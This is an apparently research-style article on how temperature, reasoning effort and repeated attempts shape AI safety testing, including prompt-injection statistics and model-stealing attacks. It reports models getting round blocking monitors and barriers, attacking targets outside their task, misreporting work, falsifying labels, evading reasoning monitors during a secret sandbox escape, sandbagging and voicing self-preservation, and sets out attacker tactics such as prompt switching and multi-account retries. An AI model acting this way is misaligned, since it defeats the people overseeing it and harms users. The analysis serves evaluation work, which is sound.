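| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Default only | Error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Deprecated | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google says to remove them | Error, if the July announcement holds |

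In safety testing, an ignored temperature value is worse than an error because the researcher may not notice it. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so a researcher who compared its refusals at 0, 0.5 and 1 would get three samples from the same setting and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. OpenRouter, an intermediary, says it also ignores the values for Opus 4.7, so the same mistake is possible there. Researchers can detect the problem by first checking whether a very high temperature visibly changes the output.

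Reporting that a test used the "default" temperature is less exact than reporting the number. A provider that no longer lets users set the temperature can change it without breaking any customer's program, or vary it from one token to the next. A system card that reports "default sampling" shows that the test matched the product on the day of the test, but readers can't use it to check months later whether the default is still the same.

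### Why providers withdrew the controls

Google Cloud's brief explanation is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results". Google's earlier explanation, repeated in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Developer Guide*, was that it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default settings. Its first guidance for Gemini 3 warned more specifically that temperatures below 1 could cause looping or worse results on difficult mathematics. The migration guides from OpenAI and Anthropic tell customers what to remove without explaining why.

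Google's reason fits the way developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many solutions under particular sampling settings, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A different temperature at inference produces sequences of tokens that were rare in training, and small errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning. This is probably the main reason for the change, but the evidence is mostly Google's own warnings, and the guides don't include measurements.

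None of the three companies' migration guides mentions cost as a reason, though some outside observers suspect that providers want more control over computing costs. Temperature itself adds almost no computation, only one division per vocabulary entry at each step. High temperatures could raise costs indirectly, because some providers speed up generation with a small model that drafts tokens for the large one to check, and fewer of the drafts may pass. But customers can still choose the effort level, which affects the computing bill far more.

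The evidence for protection against copying is much better, but it mainly concerns log probabilities and logit bias. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal representation and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

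The leak was possible because that final layer multiplies a list of a few thousand numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. With so few inputs, the scores can't vary independently, so someone who collects enough of them can work out the layer's width and then much of the matrix. The APIs returned log probabilities for only a few top tokens, but users could obtain the others through logit bias. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

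OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to an attack disclosed by Carlini and colleagues. One defence they proposed was to refuse requests that combined logit bias with log probabilities. The attack recovered only the final layer, a small part of a model, but it gave providers a concrete reason to restrict both features two years before the wider withdrawal. The attack doesn't explain why providers removed temperature, which exposes no scores.

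Copying can also mean training a rival model on a large number of outputs. Log probabilities would help with that because they carry more information per token than the text alone, and a higher temperature would make the outputs more varied. But OpenAI restricts log probabilities only when reasoning is on, so customers can still get them from three GPT-6 models. That would be a strange gap if copying were the main concern, although the most capable models don't offer log probabilities.

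Safety is also a plausible reason for removing the settings. Older research on attacks found that changing only the decoding settings could weaken some open-weight models' refusals. Removing the settings prevents such attacks on a provider's own API, whatever the motive. But the migration guides don't mention safety, and a provider that considered temperature dangerous would have little reason to leave it available when reasoning is off.

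The suggested replacements don't control token choice in the same way. For more consistent output, Google recommends explicit rules in the system instruction, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests the thinking level or a JSON schema. Instructions change the tokens' scores and a schema restricts the format, but the software still draws tokens at random within those limits. Customers who want more variety, such as a team that asks several agents for different hypotheses, now have to vary the prompt, and so do testers who want to cover that use.

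### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Testers have often used a temperature of 0 to make results repeatable. The software then always takes the token with the highest score, which in theory removes all randomness, but the scores can change slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Providers process requests from several customers in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With common software, a different batch size changes the order of some additions inside the model. The effect on a token's score is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the runs diverge from there.

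In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers matched. The new version was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

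These differences can also affect test scores. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent, Chittams and colleagues, 2024) tested five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings meant to give the same output every time. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it controls the random draw and not the scores the model gives each token. When OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023, it promised only a best effort at repeatability.

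Even a perfectly repeatable test at temperature 0 can miss unsafe responses that customers might get at a higher temperature. In the two-continuation example, the model would refuse every time at 0 but have a 1.8% chance of complying at 1. For a product that runs at 1, a tester learns more from repeated runs at 1.

### Whether refusals change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether temperature and seed affect refusals in four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five seeds at each temperature, giving 20 answers per prompt and 17,520 per model. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

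Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the 876 prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Decisions became less consistent as the temperature rose, but they weren't perfectly consistent even at 0, which one would expect given the rounding problem. A single run agreed with the overall verdict for a prompt about 92% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt.

The 18% to 28% range probably overstates how often the models changed their decision. One dissenting answer out of 20 is enough to count a prompt as unstable, so a single mislabelled answer can make a stable prompt look unstable. If the judge mislabelled 1% of answers at random, about 18% of stable prompts would show at least one false change (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real mistakes are less random, since a judge tends to label similar answers in the same way. Still, a second judge agreed with the first on only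 89% of the answers compared, so the error rate may well be above 1%. The loss of consistency at higher temperatures is harder to attribute to the judge alone, although more varied answers may also be harder to judge.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to the models that providers sell now. The four models tested are small. A frontier model with better safety training may have wider gaps between the probabilities of refusal and compliance on most prompts, which would make its decisions vary less, but long reasoning adds many random draws before the decision, which could make them vary more. Outside researchers can't repeat the temperature comparison on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra through the providers' own APIs. They can still run each prompt several times at the default setting and count how often the decision changes, which measures the variation that customers get.

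## Reasoning effort and switching reasoning off

Customers can no longer set the temperature on most of the newest models, so reasoning effort is the main remaining setting for changing how a model works on a request. It can greatly affect ability. On one coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 solved well over twice as many tasks at the highest level as at the lowest. Developers have published far less about how effort affects refusals, honesty or resistance to attack, and the existing results are mixed.

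### How a level differs from a token allowance

Users set the effort level by including a word such as "low" or "high" in the request. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, that word is a line in the system prompt, and OpenAI trained the models to write longer or shorter reasoning depending on the level. Closed models probably work similarly. OpenAI describes the setting as guidance on how much to think, and says that at every level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones. At high effort, a model may therefore use a few dozen tokens on a sum and tens of thousands on a proof.

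Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a number instead of a named level. A customer can give Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of up to 24,576 tokens, or enter −1 to leave the amount to the model. Google warns that the model may go over or under the budget, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls it a soft limit. The only hard limit is the cap on output tokens. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google recommends named levels.

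The same effort level can produce very different amounts of reasoning on different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning at medium effort is substantially shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's at medium, and its length may change between earlier and later versions of Astra during training, even at the same effort level. Testers can easily account for this by reporting the average number of reasoning tokens alongside the level, since the APIs return the count with each response.

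### Levels, defaults and the off switch

The table shows the levels for a selection of models.

| Model | Levels | Can customers switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No, "none" returns an error |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | up to max | No, "none" returns an error |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low upwards (default medium) | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | none upwards (default medium) | Yes |
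| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Fable 5.1 | low, medium, high (default), xhigh, max | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | low, medium (default), high | No, "minimal" returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | minimal, low, medium (default), high | Nearly, with "minimal" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal (default), low, medium, high | Nearly, with "minimal" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high (default) | No |
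| Gemini 2.5 Flash | budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Yes, with a budget of 0 |

Developers are removing the option to switch reasoning off from their most capable models. GPT-5.2 did not reason unless the customer asked it to, but the levels listed in OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* start at low. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5.1 has no option to turn reasoning off either. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes reasoning as "always on" for the two Fable models and Claude Opus 5.5, but not for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which suggests that customers can still switch it off in those two models.

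Defaults also differ between models, which affects which results matter most to ordinary customers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal, so a customer who never changes the setting gets almost no reasoning, and a safety test at high effort would be a poor guide to what that customer experiences. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons extensively by default, so a high-effort test would be more relevant to its ordinary customers.

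A model can still answer without reasoning even if users can't switch its reasoning off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what Astra can do without a chain of thought (its written reasoning). It ran the model at low effort with a system prompt that told it to give the final answer immediately, without planning or checking. Astra complied almost perfectly, and in one set of about 71,000 samples it produced no reasoning tokens. It still got 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 77% of a set of competition maths problems right. GPT-5.5 with reasoning off got 64% and 39%, although its prompt and sampling were different.

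The study estimates that Astra, without reasoning, can do about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the study had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assume a score of zero on them. But UK AISI reached a similar figure using only maths problems. It estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

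OpenAI says it has no plans to offer Astra without reasoning. It finds the model's ability without reasoning concerning because a monitor would see only the model's actions. Yet a customer can apparently suppress most of the reasoning with a short instruction. A tester who used only neutral prompts would miss this behavior, even after testing all five reasoning effort levels.

A model may also reason when its setting suggests it won't. Google says the "minimal" setting doesn't guarantee thinking is off, because the model may still reason briefly about complex tasks. Google Cloud notes that text resembling reasoning may still appear in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer when the budget is 0. A researcher comparing "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" should check the outputs before trusting the labels.

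Fable 5.1, like some OpenAI models, also lets customers change effort partway through a conversation. GPT-5.6 models by default carry their available reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, so reasoning done at one effort level can affect turns at another. A customer might plan a task at max effort and then carry it out at low effort to save money, with the plan still available to the model. Testing max and low effort separately doesn't cover that sequence.

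### How much ability depends on effort

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, gives better evidence than most because its designers ran every model at every available reasoning-effort level. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 programming tasks written by maintainers of open-source projects. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement that a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise, it gets a score that also reflects quality. Each model attempts each task five times per level, and the published result is the model's average at its best level.

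Anthropic's Fable 5 card reports pass rates at xhigh effort on the 50 hardest tasks of 30.2% for Fable 5, 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for GPT-5.5. The card shows the other effort levels in a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, estimates from the chart that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and about 30.9% at max. The chart plots pass rates, so these estimates should probably be compared with the 30.2% rather than with Fable 5's quality-weighted score of 29.3%.

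On that reading, almost all of the gain comes before the step from xhigh to max. Fifty tasks with five attempts each make 250 runs, and xhigh and max differ by about two runs, too few to be meaningful. Low and max differ by nearly 50.

At low effort, Fable 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 at xhigh, so a tester who used only that setting might have concluded that the new model was no advance. At medium, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 beats every other model at any effort level. Fable 5 also leads at every level from medium upwards on CursorBench, a coding benchmark that the software company Cursor ran itself.

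GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from more effort on the same FrontierCode tasks. Digital Applied reads its scores as flat at around 5% to 6%. So testers can't assume that one model will respond to effort as another does. Lu and colleagues report a score of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 at its best effort level, slightly above the 5.7% that Anthropic lists at xhigh. Some of that difference may be luck, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a little too high. In a test of dangerous ability, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

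GPT-5.6 Sol improves more steadily. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists its scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, as 51 at low, 56 at medium, 57 at high, 59 at xhigh and 61 at max. The estimated cost per task rises from $0.18 at low to $0.95 at max. Moving from low to medium adds five points for 11 cents per task, while moving from medium to max adds another five for 66 cents. Most customers would reasonably stop at medium, but the extra 66 cents would matter little to someone trying to break into a valuable system.

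Sometimes more effort doesn't help. Stet's *Opus 4.7 Low Vs Medium Vs High Vs Xhigh Vs Max* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 29 real tasks from one open-source code library. Medium effort had the best pass rate and the best code-review quality, while the three higher levels cost more without improving the results. With only 29 tasks, each one accounts for more than three percentage points of the pass rate, so the exact order of the levels may well be due to chance. Still, the result fits Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.7 can overthink at max effort.

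### What a test at one level can miss

Testing at a low effort level could leave a model just under a threshold, as with the virology score described earlier. If a developer set a limit of 20% on a dangerous task and the model scored as Fable 5 does on FrontierCode, it would be under the limit at low effort and about ten points over it at max.

A model can have the same average score at two reasoning levels but solve different tasks at each. Suppose it solves 50 of 100 tasks at medium and 50 at max, but only 40 of them are the same. A test at either level would give a score of 50%, while a customer who tries both levels on every task would solve 60 tasks. Trying the second level gives the model another attempt, possibly a better one than a retry at the same level, because the model may take a different approach. Published averages for each level can't reveal this because they don't show which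 tasks the model solved.

OpenAI describes its dangerous-capability results as a lower bound, and says that longer runs, other prompts or different software around the model could reveal more capability. A lower bound is more useful when readers know how hard the testers tried to elicit capabilities. The best result from testing at five reasoning-effort levels is a much stronger lower bound than a result at one level chosen in advance.

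### Attacks and refusals at different levels

Two research papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether longer reasoning makes a model safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different amounts of reasoning. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even without any training against those attacks. More reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous and an attacker could find a wording that they arguably allowed. The team also described attacks meant to make a model reason less. The prompt that stopped Astra's reasoning had a harmless purpose, but it suggests that such attacks are still possible.

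*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele, Chen et al., 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. With longer reasoning, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o-series models tended to mistake a problem for a familiar one it resembled. On a set of questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. That finding comes from answers to questions, so it is weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent with tools.

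The two results are compatible. Extra reasoning probably helps when the model has a clear rule to check its behaviour against, such as ignoring instructions in a web page. It can hurt when the extra text gives more weight to a distraction or a bad argument. Both teams tested models that are now more than a year old, so their findings may not hold for models with newer safety training.

Comparable results for current models are scarce. The refusal and malicious-use chapters of the Fable 5 card have no breakdown by effort. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say which effort level either model used, so a customer who runs an email agent at low effort to save money can't tell whether the 8.5% applies.

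One comparison in the Astra card shows that the reasoning level matters. OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and the improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. Testing only at max would have understated the benefit for customers who use very low settings.

### Tests of conduct at maximum effort

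Reports on several of the newest tests of model behavior do include the effort level, which is usually the highest. The table shows three tests from OpenAI, all run without the safeguards applied to customers' requests.

| Behaviour at maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
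| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

In the first two tests, the model has just met an obstacle and can stop, look for a permitted alternative or continue despite it. The third test gives the model extremely hard hacking problems but also leaves open an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. OpenAI also found that at maximum effort Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was missing, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra did.

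As in the sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2, longer reasoning could make a model more likely either to find a way round a barrier or to recognise that it should stop. There is a good argument that the first effect is stronger here, because a model that keeps working on the hardest tasks runs out of legitimate approaches and becomes more likely to take the forbidden route. If this is right, max is the worst case, and models should get round barriers less often at lower levels.

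However, results at max alone can't test that argument. We also can't conclude much about other situations from the zero in the last row. OpenAI says the test covers two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Lower effort seems to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to complete an ordinary coding task while secretly breaking out of its sandbox and disabling a monitoring process. Another model then read Astra's reasoning and tried to detect the sabotage. Astra escaped detection more often at lower effort. At higher effort, it wrote longer reasoning and tended to mention the secret task somewhere in it. Astra never escaped detection in this test when the monitor could also see its actions.

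OpenAI finds that monitoring improves as reasoning gets longer. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and the gap is especially large at medium effort, partly because Astra more often writes very little reasoning or none. A developer that tests its monitor only at max effort would therefore probably overestimate how well it works for customers who use medium effort.

High effort doesn't guarantee, however, that a monitor will have much reasoning to read. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained none.

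### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research measured this in a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort, the second-highest level, and in 50.6% at max. GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7% at xhigh. Apollo could not include GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

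The increase from xhigh to max may reflect longer reasoning, which gives a model more room to mention a suspicion, rather than greater suspicion in Astra. If the chance of a mention were the same in every stretch of text, about a third more text would raise the rate from 41.1% to 50.6% (ln 0.494 / ln 0.589 ≈ 1.33). An increase of that size is plausible, since in Dubach's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost per task rises by about half between the same two levels.

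For the same reason, a low rate at low effort wouldn't be very reassuring. A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and a model that writes almost no reasoning will almost never mention a test. Comparing rates across effort levels would be more informative if testers also reported how much text the model produced at each level.

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model so often mentioned being tested.

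OpenAI has some evidence that awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the simulation of Codex tasks described earlier, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra's reduction in flags for serious misbehaviour rose from 53% to about 57%. This check excludes only stated awareness, so it can't rule out an effect from unstated awareness.

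Suspicion also does not always improve behaviour. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes attacked targets outside the task anyway. These attacks could be harmless if Astra only makes them when it has correctly recognised a simulation. However, UK AISI points to earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described part of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. If higher effort leads a model to question its surroundings more often, it could also lead to more mistakes of this kind.

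### Why the right level depends on the test

Tests of ability can sensibly start at the highest effort. A determined user will rarely mind the cost, and a model can usually still show its abilities when it treats a task as a possible test. The main exception is deliberate underperformance. When told to underperform, Astra can do so in ways that are hard to detect. Testers should also run at least one lower level, since the results for Opus 4.7 and for Fable 5 on Vending-Bench show that max isn't always the strongest setting.

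Tests of conduct should include the default and lowest available effort levels as well as the highest. Most customers probably use the default, which is often lower than max. On Astra, max had the higher of the two measured rates of evaluation awareness, which makes good behaviour at that setting harder to interpret. Max also tends to give monitors more text to read than customers' requests would. Testers should still include it because persistence may cause more trouble at max.

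Testing several effort levels takes many more runs when failures are rare. Testers need roughly 1,100 runs at each level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, at the usual 5% significance threshold. At those rates, Apollo's 10,000 runs would have been enough to cover all five of Astra's levels. At the 0.17% rate Apollo measured, dividing the runs equally would give 2,000 runs and only about three or four failures per level, enough to detect a large increase at one level but not a doubling.

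## Several attempts and pro modes

Apollo found that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who ran the task once would almost certainly miss this, but a customer who ran it 400 times would have about an even chance of seeing it. Providers can fix the temperature but not the number of attempts, because a customer's program can always send the prompt again. OpenAI also sells a pro mode, in which the model does extra work, and has argued that safety tests of the ordinary model largely cover such a setting.

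### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. Success means whatever the test looks for, such as a working exploit, a harmful answer or a deleted file.

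This chance is known as pass@k. A tester could measure pass@5 by running five attempts on each task and checking whether any succeeded, but that gives a single yes or no per task, so the result is noisy. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The tester runs n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

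Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 126 of them leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Estimates made this way are too low on average. The observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the formula flattens out as p rises, so an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. A test of dangerous ability that uses this method therefore tends to understate the danger.

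The estimator is right on average, but any one estimate can be imprecise. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.25% to 45%, and so with a pass@5 from about 1% to 95%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases that one program passes as separate attempts, because a program is one attempt however many tests it is checked against.

### What a clean result rules out

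If a model fails in none of 300 runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 runs would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

At that upper bound, a customer who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one failure. So a test with no failures can't rule out that someone else making the same number of attempts would very probably get one.

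Some recent tests recorded no successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent and alike, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. In a coding test in its September card, Anthropic found no successful attacks among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the rate could be as high as 0.8%. A second test with a stronger attacker found none among 2,826 such requests, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1%.

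Those two results apply only to requests that the classifiers let through. The cyber classifier diverted most of the others to Opus 4.8, so we can't tell how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. They may well have been the more dangerous requests.

### Why simple extrapolation fails

The formula uses a single value of p, but success rates usually differ a lot between prompts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two imaginary sets of three problems. The chances of solving each problem are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. With one attempt per problem, the average scores are 53% for the first set and 13% for the second. With 20 attempts, they are 67% and 84%, so the second set now scores higher. The first set gains little from repetition because its two easy problems are usually solved within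 a few attempts and its hard one is rarely solved even with 20.

Anthropic's September card shows the same effect in real data. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column of the table shows how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attack if they had all had the same success rate.

| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal rates |
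|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | about 18 |

Nine scenarios withstood 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 even though nearly one attempt in ten succeeded overall. Most of the successes must have come from a smaller group of weak scenarios. (Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid Fable 5.1 requests in this test, so that row mostly describes the older model.)

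Which of two models does better can also depend on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. In a computer-use test with 2,800 attempts per model, Opus 5 failed five times, all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1 failed once in each of two scenarios. Anthropic says the difference in failed attempts is within the noise, and the difference in scenarios must be too.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles the variation by giving each prompt its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1). It also separates an attacker who draws a new random prompt for every attempt from one who repeats the same prompt. Suppose the average success rate is 1% but most prompts are close to zero, as in a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. An attacker who makes 100 attempts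 with new prompts has a 63% chance of success, as the simple formula predicts. With 100 repeats of one randomly chosen prompt, the chance is about 22%, and 1,000 repeats raise it to about 37%. If the first few dozen tries fail, that prompt's success rate is probably close to zero, and the attacker would do better to switch to another prompt.

Attempts on one prompt can also depend on each other. When a model keeps failing because it lacks some knowledge, switching to a different model may help more than trying again. Help Net Security relays a claim from an unnamed security firm that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. By contrast, an attacker who learns something from each refusal has a rising chance of success, so the simple formula could give too low an answer.

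Grading errors also add up over many attempts, as they probably did in Larsen's study of refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an example from a test that repeated unchanged requests to models run through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, at its standard temperature. The attack appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but on 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. The corrected figures are still high for a method that only repeats the request. The study also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. It recommends publishing the record of each attempt and the failure rates at several numbers of attempts.

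### Controls on the number of attempts

Some APIs can return several answers to one request. In Google's Gemini API, the candidateCount parameter sets the number of answers. According to *Google Vertex AI / Gemini API Reference*, an unofficial guide last checked against Google's documentation in March 2026, the default is 1 and the maximum is 8 for Gemini 2.0 and later. The guide rates its overall confidence as medium, so the limit may differ on the newest models.

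OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has long had a similar parameter, n, which OpenAI left out of the newer Responses interface. OpenAI doesn't support tool calls through Chat Completions for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers can't use n to start several tool-using runs of either model at once.

These parameters are a convenience, so removing them does little for safety. A program can get around a limit of eight answers per request by sending more requests in a loop, which takes a few lines of code. Rate limits only slow the loop down. At 60 requests a minute, 1,000 attempts take about 17 minutes.

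Account bans matter more. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%. Without bans, an attacker who kept going would eventually succeed. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 60%, so the protection depends on both how good the monitoring is and how hard it is to open new accounts. In its September card, Anthropic makes the general point that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

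Bans protect much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Each inbox is then a separate attempt, and the requests come from innocent customers. If the email's hidden instruction had a 0.1% chance of working on each of a thousand agents, the attacker would have a 63% chance of compromising at least one.

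### Attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic has published prompt-injection results by number of attempts for several models. The next table compares the result for the largest number of attempts with the value calculated from the one-attempt rate using the simple formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the July figures for Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

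| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% at 200 | 100% |
| Opus 5, July edition | 0.2% | – | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, September edition | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, September edition | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% |
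| Fable 5.1, September edition | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is fairly close at 10 attempts (38% against the measured 33.6%) but far too high at 100. Based on the one-attempt rate of 4.7%, it predicts that attacks would succeed against almost every target within 100 attempts, but they failed against more than a third. Using 4.7% itself as the estimate for 100 attempts would be a larger error in the other direction.

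The formula matches the published figures for Fable 5.1 because there were so few successes. Gray Swan recorded five in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, which the card rounds to 0.1%. Putting 0.07% into the formula gives the published values of 0.7% at 10 attempts and 1.0% at 15. These two values therefore add little information beyond the five successes. With a count this small, the true one-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

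Results from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September for the same model. In between, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with its blocking classifiers on. According to Anthropic, these classifiers do not make the models less robust on this benchmark, so the new attacks probably caused the increase.

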